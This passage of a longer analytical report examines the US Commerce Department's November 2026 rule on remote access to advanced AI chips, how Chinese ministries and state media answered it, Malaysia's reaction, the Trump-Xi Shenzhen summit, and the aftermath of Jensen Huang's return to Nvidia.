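The state press also played down Beijing's part in Nvidia's shrinking prospects in China. Zhang blamed them largely on Washington's restrictions, but reported in the next paragraph that the Chinese side had not released the H200s in Hong Kong. Hovagim reported the same stockpile and Beijing's directive steering state-funded data centres towards domestic chips. He presented both as results of the American "blockade", although Washington had already licensed the H200 for sale.

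### Tone and audience

Mao had accused Washington of fabricating a story, but in the same answer she spoke of building constructive relations. The unsigned commentary offered no such conciliation and ended by suggesting that Washington might already be choosing its next victim. The ministry's published answers never mentioned Huang's ancestry, which became a central theme in Global Times and Yicai. State media could make an accusation of racism days before Xi was due to host Trump without any ministry having to defend it.

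The business articles were milder. Xiang told Chen Qingrui that political interests might be behind the scandal, but that this possibility "should not be confused with an established finding". Mao had shown no such caution about who made up the spy story. Chen ended by writing that good business ties with China would serve Nvidia's long-term interests, which reads more like an invitation than a threat.

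Mainland readers may have read a different account. Two days before the first of these pieces, National Business Daily was covering the story in Chinese mainly as a personal scandal. Global Times publishes separate Chinese and English editions, so its English articles are a poor guide to what people in China were reading about the resignation.

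## The US rule of 16 November and Beijing's two warnings

The US Commerce Department filed its rule on remote access on Monday 16 November. Ma Jihua had expected the new curbs to have little effect. The rule targeted Chinese companies that rent American AI chips abroad and traders who smuggle the chips into China through other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries condemned it the next day, but only the commerce ministry spoke of countermeasures.

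### The gap in the old controls

Chinese companies had two legal or half-legal ways to use chips that they could not import. One was to have an overseas subsidiary buy them. US rules had required a licence for such sales since November 2023, because the requirement depended on where a company had its headquarters, not on the delivery address. The Trump administration seems not to have enforced this requirement for about a year. A single anonymous industry source, quoted by the South China Morning Post, estimated that subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of chips this way. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it would enforce the requirement.

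The other way was to rent chips by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this was legal until November. The Commerce Department wrote a rule about what exported chips may be used for, without waiting for Lawler's bill.

### What the rule requires

The official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its main provision requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

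This requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre that buys chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, because that changes their use. This applies even if the present owner took no part in the original sale. The requirement also covers chips built into foreign-made servers. US rules normally exempt foreign goods with only a small share of American content, but suppliers cannot rely on that exemption when they know of a prohibited use.

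The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS justified this by saying the five countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

The rule has two large exceptions. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without a licence, as long as the supplier reports the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The data-centre requirement also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security.

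So a Malaysian operator that wants 2,000 H200s needs a licence whoever its customers are. A German operator needs one only if it plans to rent enough of them to Chinese companies. Microsoft could equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence. But the exemption for American companies covers only the five-country requirement, so Microsoft would still need permission to rent large numbers of the chips to Alibaba.

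The recommender exception should help companies like ByteDance, which owns TikTok. It will be hard to enforce, because the same GPUs can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. A data-centre operator would have to know what its customer was running.

BIS said the rule was meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. In its press release, BIS argued that remote computing should not let anyone get around the limits on physical shipments. It also warned in the rule that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". Possible consequences include import restrictions, more licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export-control system.

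A less noticed part of the rule affects chip factories and packaging companies. They already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. The rule leaves them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is in a country to which AI chips can be exported only with a licence. Those countries now include the five as well as China.

The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. An AP report carried by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), wrongly said that it took effect immediately, three days earlier. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way got 30 days. Because it is an interim final rule, BIS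 is taking comments until 19 January while it is in force. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had already reported that officials were completing it.

Chinese accounts give the rule two titles. The foreign ministry's transcript uses the correct one, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". Xinhua uses "addressing remote access to American super intelligence technology", which comes from the headline of the BIS press release. (The Trump administration's documents use "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI.) The transcript has the wrong date in Phoenix TV's question, which puts the Commerce Department's release of the rule on 16 October, a month early and two weeks before the first report about Alice Huang. Anyone relying on the transcript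 alone could wrongly conclude that the rule came before the scandal.

### The threshold in chips

In August 2026, BIS was already telling licence applicants to calculate aggregate TPP by adding the TPP of each chip, according to CustomsMobile's copy of its instructions. The new rule uses the same term, so the same method should apply.

An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. The American measure doesn't count that.)

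- TPP of one H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- Chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H200s without a licence. In practice, operators buy H200s in servers of eight, so the 95th server exceeds the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from January 2026, puts the H200 among chips with a TPP below 21,000, which is consistent with this result. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough to require a licence.

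The threshold of 757 H200s is small by the standards of the largest AI companies. ByteDance and Tencent each had American licences for up to 100,000 H200s, more than a hundred times as many. But 757 chips are still useful. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model on which it built its January 2025 reasoning model, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H200s. The same job would take around five months on 757 H200s. Leading models now need far more computing power than V3 did, so the threshold would stop a Chinese company from training one in a rented data centre, but the company could still train a model like V3 there.

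Morrison Foerster reads the threshold as applying to the computing power that goes to Chinese customers, not to the size of the whole data centre. The wording refers to "companies" in the plural, so it probably adds those customers together. Ten start-ups renting 80 H200s each would then exceed the threshold, although none of them could train a large model alone.

Sites also count together if their owners network them to share work and data as one system. Two unconnected data centres with 750 H200s each should stay below the threshold. Splitting chips this way is of little use for training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It could be a loophole for inference, since a company can answer users' questions from many unconnected sites.

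The H200 is a slightly odd example because Washington also licenses its export to China. BIS has reviewed those export applications case by case since January 2026, on conditions that include customer screening and independent testing of the chips in the United States. A Chinese company that rents H200s abroad because Chinese customs won't let them in now also needs the foreign company renting them out to have a US licence. The rule should matter more for Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could rent abroad but not import under any licence.

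### The two statements of 17 November

Guo Jiakun answered a question about the rule at the foreign ministry's briefing on Tuesday. The ministry's transcript is marked 17:46. Global Times published the commerce ministry's firmer warning at 21:27, so it probably came second.

| | Foreign ministry | Commerce ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Guo's answer to Phoenix TV | Spokesperson's statement |
| On national security | The US is "overstretching" the concept | The US has "generalized" the concept |
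| On other countries | The US interferes in China's "normal trade and tech cooperation" with them | The US "arbitrarily interfered" in trade between Chinese and foreign companies |
| Strongest label | "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" | No equivalent |
| On past agreements | The rule runs counter to "common understandings" | It departs from the "important consensus" of the two heads of state |
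| On talks | Nothing | Asks for "consultation and cooperation" |
| Warning | China "will do what is necessary" | China "will take countermeasures" if the US insists on going its own way |

The two warnings make nearly the same accusations. "Overstretching" and "generalized" look like translations of the same verb, 泛化, which Chinese officials regularly use in this complaint. Guo used harsher labels but made a vaguer threat. The commerce ministry left out "coercion", named countermeasures and offered talks, as one would expect from the ministry that negotiates with Washington.

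They also said they were protecting different things. Guo spoke of China's "legitimate and lawful rights and interests", a phrase Chinese officials often use when foreign measures hurt Chinese companies. The commerce ministry spoke of "national sovereignty, security and development interests", which presents the dispute as one over the interests of the state. The same phrase appears in Article 1 of China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which authorises countermeasures against foreign restrictions, though the ministry did not invoke the law.

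The commerce ministry's condition was vague enough for Beijing to decide for itself when the United States had "insisted". Taken literally, the condition was met two days later, when Washington let the rule take effect. But BIS could still change the rule after the comment period or grant licences generously, and existing data centres had until February. Such a vague threat is useful the day before a summit because it puts pressure on Washington without committing China to act while Trump is a guest in Shenzhen.

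Both ministries were firmer about the trade truce than Mao had been on 13 November, when she would not say whether such a rule would violate it. Neither said which understanding Washington had broken. Trump and Xi had agreed in 2025 to suspend particular measures. The main American concession on export controls was to suspend the "Affiliates Rule", which extended US restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. The two sides may also have had a general expectation that neither would escalate, but that is much weaker than a promise about rented chips.

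Xinhua's English account of Guo's answer is a little harsher than the ministry's. In Xinhua's version, he said the United States "even wantonly interfered" with normal trade and was "unjustifiably suppressing" Chinese industry. The ministry's transcript has only "interfere" and "go after". Bell found that the ministry dropped the same adverb from its English in 2022, so Xinhua's version is probably closer to what Guo said.

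### How the warnings compare with earlier ones

Most of Guo's wording was routine. In October the ministry had already accused Washington of overstretching national security, over a ban on US government agencies using DeepSeek. "Do what is necessary" is a variant of the stock phrase about necessary measures.

The commerce ministry had made a more specific threat in May 2025, in the dispute over Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS had warned that using those chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. Eight days later the ministry replied that any organisation or person who carried out the American measures, or helped carry them out, might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The threat applied to companies in third countries too, so a data-centre operator in Malaysia could in theory have faced American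 penalties for using Huawei's chips and Chinese penalties for refusing them.

The November 2026 warning put no such pressure on foreign companies. The ministry directed it at "the US side" and did not tell operators in Malaysia or Singapore to ignore the rule. This was probably deliberate, because Chinese companies need those operators and Beijing was presenting itself as the defender of their trade with China.

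Mild wording from Beijing has sometimes come before severe action. When BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025, the commerce ministry promised only "necessary measures". Ten days later it announced sweeping new export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. The two governments later suspended the rule and the controls. The American suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to a list of recent regulations in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). "Countermeasures" is a stronger term than "necessary measures", but on this record the ministry's wording does not reliably predict what China will do.

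### Diversion and the complaint about third countries

Washington's argument about diversion rests largely on Megaspeed, and officials have now confirmed more of that case. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had begun investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. According to ABC News, American agents and Singaporean police then inspected the company's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, and the Justice Department took over a criminal inquiry. Singapore's government separately confirmed that it had looked into possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia.

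Well before the affair became public, two governments took seriously the suspicion that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, though none of this proves that it did. Their early concern makes it difficult to dismiss diversion as an excuse that Washington invented in November.

AFP asked Guo whether China knew of any Chinese firms that had obtained Nvidia technology from Megaspeed. Guo said that he had just answered a related question and that China's position on American chip exports was consistent. He had called the spying allegation a smear, but he did not deny the smuggling. This weakens Beijing's case, because chips that enter China on false paperwork are hard to describe as "normal trade".

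The phrase fits renting better, since most of the industry understood renting to be legal. BIS has tried to cast doubt on that, and Morrison Foerster called some of the rule's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Renting is also not diversion, since nobody moves the chip. The American argument is that a Chinese company can train the same model on a chip in Johor as on one in Shanghai. That is a good argument if the aim is to limit Chinese AI, but anyone who makes it concedes much of Guo's point that Washington is targeting an industry and not only smugglers.

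The Megaspeed case also can't justify the choice of all five countries, because it concerns Singapore and Malaysia and has no bearing on Brazil. BIS's Entity List is a narrower tool that imposes licence requirements on named companies, and PolicyRisk's list includes seven additions to it from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on 23 November. The argument for a country-wide licence is that smugglers can set up a new company faster than BIS can blacklist the old one. But it also makes honest Brazilian and Indonesian buyers wait for Washington's permission.

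American treatment of the United Arab Emirates makes the diversion argument look less principled. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security let the Emirati government and certain companies receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The bureau's *News and Updates* attributes this to the country's commitment to preventing diversion, but also to its military partnership with the United States and its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure. If a government can earn an exemption partly by investing in America, there is some reason to see the licence as leverage.

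The charge of "economic coercion" therefore has some basis, though the best evidence for it concerns the five countries more than China. BIS threatened import restrictions against governments that fail to enforce a US rule on their own territory. Guo did not mention that threat, though it would have supported his argument better than anything he said.

"Long-arm jurisdiction" is an accurate description of the rule, which lets officials in Washington decide whether a Malaysian company may rent a chip made in Taiwan to a customer from Hangzhou. But Beijing can hardly object in principle, because it has tried to do the same. Its rare-earth controls of October 2025 would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. China suspended the controls before that part took effect, so it has less experience with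 such rules than the United States.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia had a lot to lose from the rule. It had attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in Shenzhen on 18 November, during the APEC summit, that operators should comply.

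Johari also wanted Washington to explain how the licences would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it officially received the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

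By 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This concedes less than it seems to, because the rule exempts American companies from the new licence for Malaysia, while the investors Anwar wanted to protect need one. His objection won't get them any chips, since Washington decides what Nvidia may ship. Malaysia can withhold help with enforcement, but that would risk the penalties for tolerating evasion.

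Anwar's position gives Beijing some support, because the leader of a third country was objecting to American limits on who may invest there. But Johari's comments the same day helped the American side. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that he asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips into Malaysia, because his own officials lacked the records they needed to enforce the controls. If Malaysia doesn't know who is importing the chips, it cannot rule out that some of them have gone on to China.

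## From the Shenzhen summit to the Senate hearing, 18 November to early December

On 18 November, the day after the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, Xi Jinping met Donald Trump's plane at Shenzhen airport. Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two had dinner that evening and held their formal meeting on 19 November, the day the remote access rule took effect.

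### Whether chips came up in Shenzhen

The only known account of the dinner is Trump's. He told Fox News that he and Xi had talked "the whole evening" and that AI was one of the subjects, according to Reuters' *Trump says he referred to ex-Nvidia boss Huang's situation 'briefly'* (2026). Asked about the Nvidia scandal, he said "We did not discuss it", then added that he might have referred to it briefly because it was "such a tragedy". *Trump May Sidestep Nvidia in Xi Talks* (Teige, 2026) had reported before the trip that US officials expected him to leave the suspected intelligence operation out of the talks.

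In the interview, Trump also said he did not want to tell Nvidia that it could make chips but not sell them, according to *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok, Trump Akui Sempat Singgung Mundurnya Bos* (Diniar, 2026), an Indonesian article based on Reuters. He said he might let the company sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once it had something newer. His term ends in January 2029, before the three years would be up. Diniar presents the chip trade as part of the conversation with Xi, but the quoted remarks are about Trump's own policy and don't include anything either president told the other about chips.

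Fox broadcast the interview on Wednesday evening US time, which was Thursday morning in Shenzhen, so it covers the dinner but not the formal meeting that afternoon.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is a Chinese account of the formal meeting. Xi asked both sides to communicate more on trade and to "address each other's concerns". He also spoke about AI's safety risks and keeping the technology under human control. The account does not mention chips, export controls or Nvidia.

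A longer version from Xinhua's Korean-language service doesn't mention them either. It adds that Xi wanted a longer list of joint projects and a shorter list of problems, and to manage disputes that could not be settled now so that they did not escalate. In this version, Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence", the term BIS had used when it announced the chip rule.

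Someone probably raised the rule at the summit, though neither government has said so. The commerce ministry had publicly asked for consultations two days before. Scott Bessent and Marco Rubio, whose departments helped draft the new curbs, were sitting beside Trump, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Xi's line about "concerns" could well be a polite summary of a complaint. The summit did not change the rule. The two presidents' meeting with Vladimir Putin the same day also brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

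Trump later gave a fuller account of Xi's opinion of Jensen Huang. "I just left President Xi", he told CNBC on 23 November, and said that Xi had called Huang the most brilliant person in the world at that business (transcript, *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO*, 2026). Xi may have paid the compliment when Trump briefly mentioned the scandal. However, Trump was arguing for Huang's reinstatement at the time, and the Chinese accounts of the meeting mention no such remark.

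The Chinese Foreign Ministry said nothing new in public. On 18 November, Guo repeated his standard answer on chip exports, and the transcripts of his briefings on 19 and 20 November contain no questions about chips or Nvidia.

### What Beijing could have used

The commerce ministry had not said which countermeasures it had in mind. China had suspended but not repealed measures from the 2025 trade war, so it could retaliate by ending a suspension rather than devising new measures. The suspensions are part of a truce with Washington that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to extend until 10 January 2027, according to Ma Tong (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

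The table combines Ma Tong's account with Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses.

| Measure | Effect when fully in force | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable entity list | Bars 11 US firms and organisations from trade with China and new investment there | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
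| Export control list | Bars exports of dual-use goods to 16 US firms and organisations | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
| Minerals ban | Blocks most exports to the US of dual-use gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Extra tariff | Adds 24 per cent to the cost of US imports | Suspended for two months from 10 November; a separate 10 per cent stays |
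| Port fees | Charges ships linked to the US | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The commerce ministry announced the decisions on the two lists on 9 November. It had put all 27 names on them in April 2025. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the ministry was carrying out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks. The ministry's Chinese text, republished by iFeng, gives the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law as one legal basis for the list.

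The suspension replaces a ban with case-by-case approval. Chinese companies still have to apply for permission to deal with any of the 11, as do exporters to send dual-use goods to any of the 16, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Officials could therefore put pressure on these firms by processing applications slowly, without announcing anything.

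Washington made matching concessions. It extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, kept 178 exemptions from tariffs on Chinese goods and continued to hold off on measures against Chinese shipping. Ma Tong noted that all this followed a video call on 6 November between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer.

The decisions of 9 November came a week before the chip rule, so they were not a weak or restrained response to it. They do show what Beijing stood to lose by retaliating, since Washington could have cancelled its side of the exchange.

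China's most powerful option was probably to restore its October 2025 controls on rare earths. That would have hurt American manufacturers quickly, but it would also have wrecked the truce.

Beijing could do less to Nvidia than it could have a year earlier, because it had already used most of its measures against the company. Chinese authorities were holding up imports of the H200, and Nvidia had stopped shipping it to China, so a further import ban would have cost Nvidia little. The market regulator could still have fined the company in the competition case over Mellanox, but that would have punished the American firm that had lobbied hardest for sales to China.

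### What Beijing did

The minerals ban was the clearest test of the commerce ministry's warning. The ban's suspension was due to lapse on 27 November, ten days after the ministry spoke of countermeasures, so the ministry could have retaliated by letting it lapse. Gallium and germanium are used to make semiconductors, so restoring the ban would also have been a fitting reply to a rule on chips.

On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension for another two months. Beijing renewed this concession one day after the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Xinhua's report of the decision does not mention the chip rule.

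Zhou Mi, of the commerce ministry's research institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But the previous suspension had lasted a year, and the ban on dual-use exports to American military users stayed in force. Analysts thought the new period roughly matched the trade truce, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a translated Voice of America report, though it runs 17 days longer than the truce. If the truce collapses in January, Beijing can reinstate the ban within weeks or wait to see what Washington does.

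Guo was mild about tariffs too. On 9 November China's tariff commission had said it would adjust its countermeasures if Washington replaced the tariffs ruled invalid. When Bloomberg asked Guo on 25 November about new American tariffs about to be announced, he replied that trade wars "serve no one's interests" and that the two sides should settle such matters by consultation, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry transcript. He did not repeat his threat over the chip rule to do "what is necessary".

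There is no sign that Beijing used any of these measures in response to the rule before the end of November. There is less evidence for the first days of December, though the market regulator's case against Nvidia was still open on 3 December. Quieter retaliation is harder to rule out, because the Chinese authorities had discouraged H20 purchases through private notices, and outsiders might not know if they had slowed an American company's applications.

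Several analysts explained the restraint by pointing to Trump himself. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told China Money Network that "Trump is Xi's best option". She said officials in Beijing believed divisions inside the administration had helped drive the latest curbs, which gave them a reason to protect their relationship with the president. If she is right, they understood Washington better than Mao Ning's charge against "the US side" suggests.

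Beijing also had reasons to wait because of the timing. Xi and Trump were due to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected a harder period from January, when a Democratic-controlled Congress would take office and press for stricter chip controls. Beijing might want to save its strongest measures for that period. The chip rule gave existing data centres until mid-February to get a licence, so Chinese companies would not feel its full effect for some time.

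This does not show that the threat was empty, since the ministry had made it conditional. But in 2025 the ministry had imposed controls on rare earths ten days after a vague warning. This time it used a firmer word, yet renewed a concession within ten days.

### The board's finding and Global Times' reading of it

On 23 November Nvidia's board brought Huang back as president, chief executive and director. The board said it had determined, based on input from senior levels of the US government, that his return posed no national security risk. Trump wrote on Truth Social that the government had "no reason to believe" otherwise.

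The next day, a reporter asked Guo about the reinstatement. "We have no comment on this," he said, as quoted in Global Times' *US politicians push stricter chip curbs on China amid Jensen Huang's return* (2026). The ministry had not commented on the resignation either.

Global Times had already commented at length on the reinstatement in an unsigned piece posted at 00:33 Beijing time on 24 November. The newspaper argued that the board's statement was "clearly a conclusion" about the allegation that Huang had been "infiltrated by Chinese spies", and added that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal must be displeased with the outcome.

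If senior officials had solid evidence that Huang had given secrets to Chinese intelligence, they would probably not have told the board that he was safe to run Nvidia. Their assurance counts against the worst version of the story, that Huang himself was compromised.

But the main allegation was that Alice Huang had worked for Chinese intelligence. That could be true even if Jensen Huang's return was safe. By late November the relationship was public, so nobody could use it to blackmail him. The board had to judge whether he would be a risk, and it could do so without deciding whether the allegation about her was true.

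Another problem is that Nvidia's directors cannot assess secret intelligence, so they relied for the finding on an administration whose president wanted Jensen Huang back. Asked about Alice Huang on 16 November, Trump said he didn't know that she was a spy and added, "We'll determine that" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump Open to Nvidia’s Huang Return, Doubts China ‘Spy’*). A week later he told CNBC that "a very thorough investigation" had found that Jensen Huang had shown bad judgment but had done "nothing wrong".

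A week is a very short time for a counter-intelligence investigation, although officials may have started long before. Trump was also talking about Jensen Huang, and did not say what investigators had concluded about Alice Huang. Senior American officials still disagreed about her, and the board had not finished its inquiry.

Trump is an unreliable source on this subject. When a reporter suggested on 16 November that Rubio had briefed him on the intelligence, Trump answered, "I haven't heard that." Mollman noted CNN's report that Rubio had prepared a memorandum based on CIA intelligence and intercepted communications. The New York Times had reported that Trump knew of the findings.

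Global Times undercut its own reading later the same day with Chu Daye's news article on the reinstatement. In it, Zhou Mi said that Washington had first used national security as a pretext to suppress a company and had then changed its stance "because of stock market or broader financial considerations". Shen Yi of Fudan University wondered whether the White House now decided Nvidia's governance. If they are right, the finding of "no national security risk" was made for political convenience and can't be relied on to settle the spying claim. The newspaper accepted Washington's judgment on national security when it helped China and otherwise called such judgments "excuses".

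Zhou's point about the stock market is plausible. Nvidia's shares had fallen 23 per cent in the previous week, Chu reported, and they rose almost 31.5 per cent on the day Huang returned, which put the price back roughly where it had started. Many Chinese internet users made the cruder accusation that those involved had manipulated the share price, and one wrote on Weibo that it was "like child's play".

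The unsigned commentary was more convincing about what might come next. It predicted more "witch hunts" in the form of investigation letters, delayed export licences and congressional hearings. It argued that these need not confirm anything, because uncertainty alone can make companies restrict themselves. That is a fair description of how political pressure can affect a business, and it also applies to Nvidia's Chinese customers after the H20 summons of 2025.

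### The demands for stricter curbs

Lawmakers from both parties attacked the reinstatement, and several wanted tighter limits on China's access to Nvidia's chips. Chu, who relied largely on Reuters for this part of the article, portrayed them as using Huang's return to advance an "anti-China agenda". Unnamed analysts called the latest moves McCarthyist and a witch hunt.

The description fits some of the examples better than others. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded by calling on Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. The bill was already eighteen months old, and the board's decision to rehire Huang is a weak reason to put tracking mechanisms in chips. Cotton was plainly using the occasion to promote a measure that hawks already wanted.

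Chuck Schumer, by contrast, promised that Democrats would investigate any wrongdoing by the Trump administration, by Huang and other Nvidia executives, and by "anyone selling out our national security for financial gain". The week before, other Democrats had opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence on the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed. Both were aimed mainly at Americans. Congress has good reason to investigate if it suspects the president of protecting a favoured company, even if the findings do no damage to China.

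Chu's third example was the blacklisting of Megaspeed, which the article said followed criticism from lawmakers and administration officials. That criticism may explain the timing of the listing, but Chu's account of it does not mention that the department began investigating the company in 2024. The listing also came on the same day as Huang's return, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington had dropped the matter to rescue Nvidia's share price.

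The political effect was still bad for Beijing. Trump's intervention put an advocate of chip sales back in charge of Nvidia, but it also gave both parties in Congress a new reason to limit the president's power. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University had warned at the time of the Shenzhen summit that the aftermath of Huang's downfall could escalate the technology dispute. He called the meeting the "friendliest, most positive" of the year between the two presidents but thought it would not change America's basic choice to compete with China.

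### Huang's testimony about smuggling

Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December, ten days after his return, that he now believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules.

This mattered more for the chip dispute than anything he said about his private life. Weeks earlier, Nvidia had claimed to have debunked the smuggling allegations against Megaspeed. Its chief executive then accepted under oath that smuggling was happening, though not that Megaspeed was responsible. Beijing could not easily dismiss him as an anti-China politician, because he had argued for years against the American controls and Global Times had spent three weeks portraying him as their victim.

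Huang had strong reasons not to say this, since evidence of smuggling helps those who want to restrict his company's sales, so the statement is more credible from him than from Cotton or Schumer. But he also had reasons to sound cooperative in front of senators who doubted his credibility, and his belief is not proof of any particular shipment. The statement supports the American case for checking shipments through third countries, but not the case against renting chips to Chinese companies.

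Guo had not denied the smuggling when AFP asked him about Megaspeed in November. Beijing could easily have condemned it, because anyone who smuggles an H200 into the mainland evades China's import approvals as well as the American controls. But condemning it would have meant admitting that the chips were getting in.

There is no known Chinese reply to Huang's testimony. The latest foreign ministry transcript cited above is from 25 November, eight days before the hearing, so the ministry may have replied at a later briefing.
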